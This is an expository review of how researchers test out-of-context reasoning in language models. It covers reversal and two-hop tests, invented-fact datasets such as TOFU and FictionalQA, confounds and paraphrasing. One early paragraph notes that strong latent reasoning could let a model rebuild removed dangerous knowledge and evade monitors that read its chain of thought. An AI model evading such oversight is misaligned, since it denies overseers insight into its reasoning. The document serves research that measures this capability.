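# Experimental methods for studying out-of-context reasoning in language models

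## What out-of-context reasoning is and how it is tested

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a language model reaches a conclusion from facts it learned in training, without those facts or the reasoning steps appearing in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by a researcher whose group ran many of the early experiments, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and telling it to answer immediately. The right answer is Camilo José Cela. The prompt contains neither Swift's birth year, 1989, nor a list of laureates, so the model has to recall the year and the laureate and connect them without writing anything down. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and then names that year's laureate, the reasoning is in context.

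Much of the interest in out-of-context reasoning comes from AI safety. Two proposed safeguards are removing dangerous knowledge from the training text and reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A model very good at out-of-context reasoning might get around both, by rebuilding the missing knowledge from scattered hints without writing out any steps. But it is hard to establish how good models are at this, because a correct answer may have been memorized. Evans thinks the answer to the Swift question probably was not, but says of such cases in general that "often we do not know for sure".

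### Learning from training and learning from the prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass, one run through the network's layers, gives a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Both reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over tokens. Chain of thought (CoT) means writing out intermediate steps before answering, which a no-CoT test does not allow.

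The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that learning from a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the model loses what it learned when the call ends.

In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) illustrated the contrast between in-context and out-of-context reasoning with two premises: A implies B, and A is true. When both premises are in the prompt, a model like GPT-4 can easily tell whether B is true. In the out-of-context version, each premise is a separate training document. The model is trained until it can reproduce both, then asked the same question without the premises in the prompt. It could answer correctly in two ways. It could retrieve the premises one after the other during the forward pass and combine them there, or training could already have combined them, so that the model only needs to retrieve the conclusion. For a chain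 of a hundred premises, Evans thought it very unlikely that a model would retrieve them one by one, but thought training might have combined some of them beforehand.

### Definitions that differ

The definition of out-of-context reasoning has changed. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) took a prompt *x* and a training document *d* whose connection is not obvious, and counted a model as reasoning out of context if its output on *x* would have been different without *d*. Evans's 2026 primer instead requires the model to reach a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, with that reasoning absent from the context window. This includes cases the earlier definition does not, such as long arithmetic answered without intermediate steps, where every number is in the prompt and no particular training document matters.

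Most experiments test a narrower case, in which the prompt contains neither the facts nor the reasoning steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues) uses the term this way, for axioms that a model sees only in training. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a mechanism in which a model deduces implications by associating concepts, even those with no causal link, and argues that this mechanism produces both true and false conclusions. Papers that use the term can therefore measure different things.

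### Four kinds of test

Some tests require the model to act on a description it saw in training. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the models a question in English as if addressing Pangolin. No training document showed a German reply. The models repeated descriptions more easily than they acted on them, and they acted on them only when the training set included many rewordings of each description.

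Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can reverse a fact learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, they trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. The models could not produce the name, though models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

Chaining joins two facts. A one-hop question requires one stored fact, and a two-hop question requires two. The unstated item that links the two facts is the bridge entity, which in the Swift example is the year 1989. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing, then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Without CoT, the models failed when both facts were invented and came from separate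 documents. With real facts from pretraining, however, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, now puts the limit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five hops.

Other tests require the model to infer a hidden fact or rule from many training examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of its distance and direction from known cities. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the location, and added noise so that the figures would not match any the model had memorized. They then asked the model what country City 50337 is in, or what people eat there. Formally, one procedure generates training documents from a hidden value *z* (here, Paris), and another generates test questions of a different form from the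 same *z*. A model can do well on the questions only by having learned *z* from the documents. In another task with this structure, the model trains on single flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and has to state the bias. In a third, it trains on pairs of inputs and outputs from a function such as "divide by three and round down" and has to state the definition.

The models beat the baselines on all the tasks, but they were unreliable and never learned some functions. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, without CoT, than after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the hidden value during training rather than when it answers. The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, though going from 10 documents to 200 in the prompt hardly helped. For reversals and logical deductions,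 putting the facts in the prompt usually works better than fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and it mostly drew more of the right inferences when they were in the prompt.

### The parts of an experiment

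Experiments of all four kinds have much the same parts, which a made-up example can illustrate. To test chaining, an experimenter first invents twenty lighthouse keepers, a lighthouse for each, and a colour for each lighthouse, using each of five colours four times. Two of the resulting facts are "Ilse Varnhold keeps the Corrany lighthouse" and "The Corrany lighthouse is green." These are fictitious facts, statements that the model cannot have encountered before the experiment.

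The experimenter then puts the facts into training documents. The keeper and the colour must appear in separate documents, because a document with both would link Ilse Varnhold directly to "green" and the model would not need to combine two facts. Each fact is written in, say, thirty wordings, which is called paraphrase augmentation. For five keepers, one per colour, the training set may also include the two-hop question with its answer. These auxiliary demonstrations show the model the kind of inference it should make, and the experimenter keeps the other fifteen keepers for the test. Balesni and colleagues divided 693 invented triplets this way, 450 with demonstrations and 243 without.

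The experimenter fine-tunes an existing model on the documents. They choose a learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), a number of epochs (passes through the documents) and a seed (the number that fixes the random choices). Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the result depends on those random choices.

The model is then given held-out prompts, whose wording appears nowhere in the training documents. The test prompt is "What colour is the lighthouse that Ilse Varnhold keeps?", with an instruction to reply in one word. Three other prompts should accompany it: the two one-hop questions (which lighthouse does she keep, and what colour is the Corrany lighthouse?) and the two-hop question again with CoT allowed. If a model answers those three correctly but fails the test, it has learned both facts and can combine them in writing, but it failed to combine them without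 CoT.

For scoring, the simplest method is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is the expected text. The alternative is to look at the probability that the model gives to the right answer, whether or not it produces that answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens after a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens.

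The last step is to compare the model's score with a baseline, because the score means little on its own. A model that had learned the five colours, but not which lighthouse has which, would be right 20% of the time, which is the chance level. A stricter comparison uses a control model, trained like the treatment model but without the facts in question, here the colour of the Corrany lighthouse. Berglund and colleagues built such a pair for one of their chatbot experiments by deleting every description of Pangolin from the control's training set. Evans suggested training another model on the conclusion itself, that Ilse Varnhold keeps a green lighthouse, and checking whether the model trained only on the premises behaves like it.

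### What else could explain a right answer

If the fine-tuned model answers "green", it may have inferred this, but it could also have reached that answer in at least five other ways. Balesni and colleagues call correct answers reached without the inference "spurious successes".

Prior knowledge is the most obvious alternative explanation for a correct answer. If the experimenter had used a real lighthouse, the model might have learned its colour in pretraining. Invented names do not fully remove the problem, because a model that answers "white" by default will be right about every white lighthouse. Testing the model before fine-tuning helps detect this. Lampinen and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, their model scored near chance on invented celebrities and nonsense words.

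The model may also have memorized the conclusion. If another language model wrote the thirty rewordings, one of them might mention Varnhold's green tower. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues had ChatGPT reword their chatbot descriptions. The rewordings sometimes contained extra material, so the researchers checked by hand that none included an example of the task. Nobody can reliably check a whole pretraining corpus this way, so the Swift question remains in doubt.

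A model can also answer correctly by guessing. If there are only five possible colours, a single correct answer of "green" is weak evidence of out-of-context reasoning. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score under 5%.

A cue in the prompt can also let the model answer without the reasoning being tested. If the question names the Corrany lighthouse, it becomes a one-hop question. If it offers a choice of colours and only green occurred in the training documents, the model can pick green without using any facts about Ilse Varnhold.

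The remaining possibility is hidden written reasoning, since many current models write out steps that the user may not see before they reply. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual defence, which combines prompts with limits on the form of the output. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the opening of its reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He acknowledged a small chance that the model still sometimes reasoned and the service did not return the text. Subramani relied on the reasoning token count that OpenAI's interface reports, which was zero for every sample.

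### What else could explain a wrong answer

If the model answers "white", it may never have learned one of the facts, which the one-hop questions should reveal. It may also lack background knowledge. For example, one invented chatbot replies to the name of a country with that country's international calling code, and a model might recognize this task but not know the code for Zimbabwe.

Exact-match scoring sometimes marks a model wrong when it has the answer, because it rejects both paraphrases such as "the colour of grass" and refusals. When GPT-4 often failed to name the celebrity child of a given parent, Berglund and colleagues were concerned that fine-tuning might have trained it to withhold information about individuals. Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning were also worse at naming the child than the parent, so refusals could not be the whole explanation.

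Poor training settings are harder to rule out because there are so many to try. A model can end up repeating a fact without using it in any other way if it is trained for too few epochs, with a badly chosen learning rate, or on three hundred copies of one sentence instead of varied wordings.

An insensitive score can also hide partial success. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer, "green", from 0.20 to 0.30, while "white" stands at 0.35. The model still outputs "white" and scores zero on exact match, but the loss on "green" has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20.

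If none of these applies, the model has a real inability, but it may not be the one the experimenter had in mind. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on altered facts about real people and things. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time but failed most two-hop questions that depended on them. Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the bridge entity with the state that the original model has when it reads that entity's name. In one model, Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from at most 28% to about 54%. This showed that the model could take the second step, but fine-tuning had stored the first fact in a form that the second step could not use. The wrong answers alone would not have been enough to distinguish this problem from an inability to take the second step.

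## Invented facts as a control for prior knowledge

A model can answer a question about real facts correctly without inference, even if it never saw the question in pretraining. For example, a model asked without CoT for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" without recalling that John Lennon performed the song, because articles about the song often mention her. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to search the pretraining text for every passage that links Ono to the song, in any wording, and few companies publish that text.

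Balesni and colleagues used a partial safeguard when they tested 19 models on real facts. They dropped any question that a model could still answer with the first item or the first relationship missing, for example from "the spouse of the performer" alone. This removes guesses based on part of the question but not memorized answers to the whole question, so they treat these scores as inconclusive.

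With invented facts, the conclusion cannot have been in the pretraining text. The experimenter also controls every document about Ilse Varnhold, and so knows how often each fact appeared in training and in what wording. The model can still guess, and its accuracy depends on how the experimenter builds the dataset.

### Building a set

Experimenters usually ask a language model to invent the names and attributes they need. Without detailed instructions, the results are repetitive. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 invent 50 authors from a generic prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and most of their book titles used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could get many of the birth years right by always answering "1975". For the final version, Maini and colleagues chose the birthplaces, birth years, genres and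 parents' occupations themselves and took title words from a catalogue of real books.

If the attributes come from a short fixed list, each should occur equally often, as the five lighthouse colours do. Otherwise a model can score above chance by always giving the most common one.

The next step is to pair names with attributes at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Berglund and colleagues did this for the reversal-curse experiments, using names and descriptions written by GPT-4. The name Daphne Barrington could therefore have been paired with any description in the set. If GPT-4 had chosen a name to suit each description, another language model with similar associations might have predicted one from the other.

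The experimenter then tests the model before training it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer each question twice, once "blind", with only the question, and once with the source document in the prompt. A question that the model cannot answer even with the document is probably faulty. Questions that it can answer blind are no use, so the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o could not answer blind. After they also removed duplicates, 3,036 of 7,500 questions were left.

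One attempt per question can miss knowledge that a model shows only occasionally. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a stricter test to find real facts that a model did not know. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown only if all 170 were wrong. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, which supports the label. With only five possible colours, 170 attempts would almost certainly include a correct guess, so the experimenter should compare the average score with the 20% expected from guessing.

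A model can score above zero on questions about invented facts it has never seen. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's reply. Before any training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, probably largely because the expected answers repeat the question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reprints one expected answer that is 22 words long, only three of which are the author's name.

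Finally, the experimenter has to keep the conclusions out of the training documents. This is easy when the documents are built from templates, but when a language model writes them, the same detail can appear in several. In FictionalQA, "Lake Ypsilon" is the answer to two differently worded questions, drawn from a corporate manual and an encyclopedia entry about the same event. A model trained without one of those documents could still learn the answer from the other, so to be safe, the experimenter has to hold back every document about an event.

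### Datasets that others can reuse

TOFU is a dataset of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Maini and colleagues made it to study unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, used four methods to unlearn 1, 5 or 10% of the authors, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Fine-tuning worked well, raising Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score from 0.36 to 0.98, but no unlearning method made a model forget the authors convincingly without making it much less useful.

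*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning. For studying out-of-context reasoning, its most useful feature is the comparison model, which can serve as a control. But most TOFU questions test direct recall of the facts used in training, so an experimenter who wants to test inference has to write new questions.

For FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 short premises for fictional events, giving it a year and some random words each time to increase variety. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a fact sheet, then wrote 15 documents from it: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions per document. The researchers trained models on the documents but not the questions, mixing in ordinary web text so that only 5% of each batch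 was fiction. At 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed only to memorize the documents word for word.

Training on the documents raised scores on the questions, and larger models improved more. Training on the fact sheets helped least, although they state the facts most plainly and the models had almost memorized them.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also compare their set with two others. *New News* has 75 hypothetical news articles and 375 questions, curated by hand. *Fictional Knowledge* relies heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel. Researchers who train small models from scratch often use synthetic biographies instead. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set that assigns invented places to real countries. The set comes in sizes from a thousand to a million facts, and the researchers have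 released the scripts that build it.

### What can still leak

A name can suggest a nationality. For TOFU, GPT-4 was instructed to base each author's name on their birthplace, gender and year of birth. The author from Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the one from Tel Aviv is Moshe Ben-David, and the one from Addis Ababa is Kalkidan Abera. A model can guess where Al-Kuwaiti was born from his name, without training on TOFU.

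A model can also guess a name from a birthplace. In *SAUL* (2026), a model was asked after unlearning to name the author born in Kuwait City. It answered "Leila Al-Sabah", which is wrong but suits the place, and said the name came from her birthplace, gender and year of birth. This explanation is so close to the instruction in TOFU's prompt that some of the prompt's wording may have ended up in the dataset.

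Other attributes in TOFU are harder to guess. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) includes answers about Al-Kuwaiti from a model retrained without the data about him. In those answers, he won a "Golden Booker Award" instead of the Prix Goncourt, and his father was a makeup artist instead of a florist. An experimenter reusing TOFU would do better to ask about parents' jobs than about birthplaces.

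Suppose the lighthouse experimenter now invents 300 keepers, ten from each of 30 countries, and asks where each was born. Blind guessing would be right once in 30 times, or 3.3%. But if the experimenter chose names to suit the countries, "Ilse Varnhold" might narrow the choice to Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Denmark. If every name narrows the choice to five equally likely countries, a model that has learned none of the facts could guess from the names and average 60 right answers out of 300, which raises the chance level to 20%. A score of 21% would then be barely better than guessing, even though it is more than six times the 3.3% figure.

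In general, the best score that a model can expect from the names alone is

$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a P(a\mid n_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $n_i$ is the name in question $i$, and $P(a\mid n_i)$ is the probability that answer $a$ is right, given only that name. If half the names narrow the choice to five countries and the other half give no clue, $c$ is the average of 20% and 3.3%, or 11.7%. Working from the average number of candidates, 17.5, would give 5.7%, which is too low.

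Likelihood scores have the same weakness. A model that uses the name to narrow 30 equally likely answers to five lowers its loss from 3.40 to 1.61 without learning any fact. A comparison with shuffled answers would not reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the match between name and country. Pairing names and countries at random solves the problem and brings the chance level back to 3.3%.

Balesni and colleagues illustrate their semi-synthetic design with an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. If other names in that dataset were as revealing, the model could have answered some questions about birth countries without learning the invented facts. This could not explain the whole result, because they used 17 datasets, and a surname gives no clue to someone's favourite programming language.

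If one language model invented all the facts, another model may be able to guess attributes even when the names give no clues. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents describing two-thirds of their invented events, then tested it on all the events with four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on events in the training set and from 30.5% to 43.4% on events the model had never seen. The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points, so almost none of the improvement depended on having seen the particular event. Without the unseen events, the experimenters could have mistaken the whole gain for knowledge of the facts.

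Poorly chosen wrong options explain some of the newly correct answers. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Learning to reject it accounts for 26% of the newly correct answers on trained events and 30% on unseen ones. The researchers looked for overlapping words and names that might explain the rest but found no clear pattern. They conclude that the model mainly learned what answers in this fictional world tend to look like. Testing the model before training cannot detect this kind of leak, because the model learns the pattern during training.

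Names that are real words cause a different problem. In their fully invented set, Balesni and colleagues gave people and cities names that are single tokens for Llama 3, such as Russ, Hay, Showing and Nobody. This let them train the model's internal state to represent the bridge entity as one token. But single tokens are generally strings that are common in ordinary text, so a single-token name is rarely new to the model.

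Because these words are paired at random, their associations don't favour the right answers on average, but they might still lead a model to wrong ones. To use the fact that someone was born in a city called Nobody, a model has to set aside the word's usual meaning. The models answered the one-hop questions, and the two-hop questions with CoT, so the names did not prevent them from learning the facts. It is less clear whether the names made chaining harder without CoT. The semi-synthetic test, in which models did chain some facts, used full names like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so the two tests differ in their names as well as their facts.

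Invented facts become a less reliable control after publication, because newer models may have been trained on them. TOFU has been online since January 2024, yet *ICCU* (2026) describes TOFU's facts as "absent from pretraining". That is true only of models whose pretraining text is older than TOFU or excludes it. Removing the dataset's files from the pretraining text would not be enough, because papers reprint its contents. Both *SAUL* and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* include the Kuwait City question with its answer.

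Lin and colleagues reused the 2023 reversal-curse dataset on LLaMA 3, which came out later, and reported the models' scores before fine-tuning. This is a sensible check for any reused dataset. Kirchenbauer and colleagues offer a more thorough remedy by publishing the code that generates FictionalQA, so others can produce a version with new events.

### What invented facts cost

A model may not store facts from fine-tuning in the same way as facts from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues note that the reversal curse affects both, which suggests that the two are similar. But they also found that models could chain an invented fact to a real one when they could not chain two invented facts, which suggests a difference. Shi's work points to a difference too, because it found that fine-tuning can store a fact in a form that the second step of a chain cannot use. A failure on invented facts is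 therefore weak evidence about what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

The model may also treat the facts as fiction, and some training sets label them that way. Balesni and colleagues' prompts introduce the people as fictional characters from a saga called "Spouses", and some of TOFU's answers contain the words "fictitious author". A model might learn such facts as true only within a story, and not connect them with what it knows about the real world. Kirchenbauer and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid science-fiction themes and the word "fictional". It is unclear how much such labels matter. A direct test would be to train two models on the same facts, one with the label and one without, and ask both the same questions.

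Learning new facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about real facts, varying the share that the model did not already know. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to hallucinate, giving wrong answers to questions about other facts that it had known before. They fitted a linear model to the results:

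$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. Accuracy is the percentage of separate test questions that the model answers correctly.

Longer training made the model lose more of what it already knew. When the training set contained only unknown facts and the researchers stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.8%. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning often have to train the model until it recalls every new fact, which is when this loss appears.

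Gekhman and colleagues used real facts that the model did not know because they were concerned that invented ones might behave differently. Kaplan and colleagues have since tested invented facts. They first reproduced the original result with real facts on smaller models, where accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 points. Then they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million facts, accuracy on known facts fell by up to 39 points for the city-like names, but by at most 4 for the identifiers.

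Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. If so, both kinds of name should cause similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues instead attribute most of the damage to interference between similar names. Before training, the model's internal representations of spliced names were already close to those of real cities. Replacing parts of the spliced names with random characters reduced both this similarity and the damage. With 10,000 facts, accuracy dropped by 10.3 points for fully spliced names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two intermediate versions, and 2.1 for the identifiers.

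Natural-sounding names make the documents more realistic but also do more damage to the model's existing knowledge. This damage matters most when a test combines an invented fact with a real one. If training on "Ilse Varnhold was born in Bergadena" has made the model forget which country Milan is in, it may fail a two-hop question about Milan. The experimenter should therefore ask the real one-hop questions again after fine-tuning. Penalizing the model during training for moving too far from its earlier predictions also helps. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with real facts, this penalty cut the loss of existing knowledge from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

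The damage can also be mistaken for successful inference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that, after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more likely even in unrelated contexts. If "green" is one of those answers, its probability may rise for every keeper, including those whose lighthouses are white. A higher probability of "green" for Ilse Varnhold is therefore evidence of inference only if it rises more for her than for the keepers of white lighthouses.

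## Rephrasing the training facts

After inventing the facts, an experimenter chooses how to word them in the training documents. In the chatbot experiments of September 2023, the wording determined whether the models could act on what they had learned. Rewording the facts helped, but it can also introduce the conclusion being tested into the training data.

### The chatbot experiments

Berglund and colleagues gave each of their seven invented chatbots a task. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a message, Narwhal labels a text's sentiment, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

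Berglund and colleagues began with the simplest possible training set, which contained one sentence describing each chatbot, copied 300 times, and no examples of a chatbot doing its task. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) for up to five epochs, then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. Averaged over the seven tasks, the model got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed this difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. One epoch worked better than five, so the problem was not just too little repetition.

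Next they replaced the copies with rewordings. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, then asked ChatGPT for more in different phrasings and styles until they had 300. A filter removed any sentence that lacked certain required words, such as "German". GPT-3 averaged 17% after one epoch on these documents.

Berglund and colleagues also tried auxiliary demonstrations. They added descriptions of three more chatbots, which were not tested, and 50 examples of each one doing its task. With both rewordings and demonstrations, GPT-3 reached about 37% accuracy, though scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt. When the descriptions were only copied, not reworded, it did no better than the untrained model, even with demonstrations. In that comparison, they kept the number of training documents fixed and changed only the share that were rewordings. Accuracy rose above the untrained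 level with just 10% rewordings.

An average of 17% is still low, and it could come mostly from one task. Each task contributes up to 14 points to the average, so a model that had learned Quokka's fixed reply and almost nothing else would score nearly as well. Quokka is also the easiest task, because its description already contains the expected reply.

The hardest version of the test spread the information over two documents. The prompt referred to the chatbot by an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", instead of its name. Some training documents said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin replies in German, but none said both. Berglund and colleagues reworded the documents about aliases too, and added demonstrations that stated which alias belonged to which name for the three auxiliary chatbots. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored only 9%. The researchers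 still believe that some out-of-context reasoning took place, because with one of the prompts GPT-3 models answered most of the questions for Latent's assistant in German, even though the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin.

### Why rewording might help

Berglund and colleagues did not establish why the rewordings worked. The most detailed evidence comes from a study that appeared in the same month. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li chose these details at random, except that the employer determined the place of work, and wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the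 people and asked the same questions about the other half.

With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. A model more than five times larger, which saw each person 1,350 times, also failed. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences in a different order each time, accuracy was 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the two changes separately:

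| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one version | fixed | 9.7% |
| 5 | varied | fixed | 41% |
| 5 | one version | shuffled | 70% |
| 5 | varied | shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order helped more than changing the words, probably because a language model learns to predict each token from everything before it. If the birth date, birthplace, university and major always come before the employer, the model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from that combination of details rather than from the person's name. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name, so the details the model relied on are missing. The results for birth dates are consistent with this. The birth date always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the model answered 33% of the questions about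 it correctly, which accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked the explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. They ran the probes at several points in each biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the last token before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies, probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them, because this model had attached the facts to the person's name.

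The explanation fits the chatbots less well because a one-sentence description has no list of earlier details for the model to rely on, although the exact words around the name "Pangolin" might play a similar role. Allen-Zhu and Li's questions also require the model to retrieve only one stored fact, which is necessary for out-of-context reasoning with that fact but not sufficient.

Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested reasoning and found that rewording the training facts was not enough for a model to reason with them. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital city, and made each capital famous for an animal. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA 3 8B on plain statements of these facts, each worded ten ways, and another on short puzzles that never stated the facts. For example, in a puzzle based on real facts, London is red, Paris is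 green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. The colours change from one puzzle to the next, so a model can reliably predict the last word only if it knows which city is the capital.

Both models answered every direct question correctly. On two-hop questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model trained on statements scored 38.8% and the model trained on puzzles scored 92.5%, both without CoT. To find out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of the right city, here Copperton, after a true statement and after its negation:

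$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio was about 0.003 for the model trained on statements, so the word "not" made almost no difference. It was 3.4 for the model trained on puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first model, despite the ten wordings, had mostly learned that "Andoria", "capital" and "Copperton" appear together, while the second had learned the fact.

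Some of the gain could come from practice at chaining facts rather than better knowledge of them. To complete "the capital of France is", a model has to work out which city is the capital and then find that city's colour in the puzzle. The two-hop questions require the same two steps, but the model has to recall the second fact from memory.

Another of their results does not have this problem. They trained a model on the plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original values, and trained it on the same statements again. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% without any change to the text. The training method therefore partly caused the poor score after ordinary fine-tuning, and an experimenter who varied only the wording would have missed this.

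### When the rewording does the reasoning

One of the chatbot rewordings, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", puts the task before the name, while the original sentence puts the name first. This doesn't reveal the answer in the chatbot test, where the prompt supplies the name and the model has to produce the behaviour. But it would reveal the answer in a test of whether a model that has learned "Pangolin replies in German" can say which chatbot replies in German, because the rewording would have taught the model to go from the task to the name.

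Rewordings can also add new information. Berglund and colleagues manually checked for examples of the chatbots' tasks, which suited their test, but other tests need other checks. Suppose the lighthouse experimenter teaches a model that a certain keeper was born in Norway, then asks for the capital of the country where he was born. In this semi-synthetic design, the model has to combine an invented fact with a real one. The model that writes the rewordings has also learned the real fact. In making a dull sentence livelier, it might write that the keeper was born in Norway, "a short ferry ride from Oslo". The trained model can then connect the keeper directly with Oslo, so a correct answer no longer shows that it chained two facts.

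Lampinen and colleagues deliberately add such conclusions to the training data to make fine-tuned models generalize better. Before fine-tuning, they have a language model work out the consequences of the training facts, using two kinds of prompt. In the first, they give the model a single sentence and ask it for rephrasings and anything else that follows from the sentence. They explicitly encourage reversals, since one of the worked examples in the prompt goes from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they give the model the whole training set together with one document and ask for all the consequences of combining them. They then add the outputs from both prompts to the fine-tuning data.

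The method worked on several kinds of inference. On the 2023 reversal-curse dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. When the added inferences were included in the fine-tuning data, it did almost as well as it did with all the facts in the prompt, where its score was nearly perfect. The method also improved performance on a hundred comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and on 69 syllogisms, such as one in which all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp.

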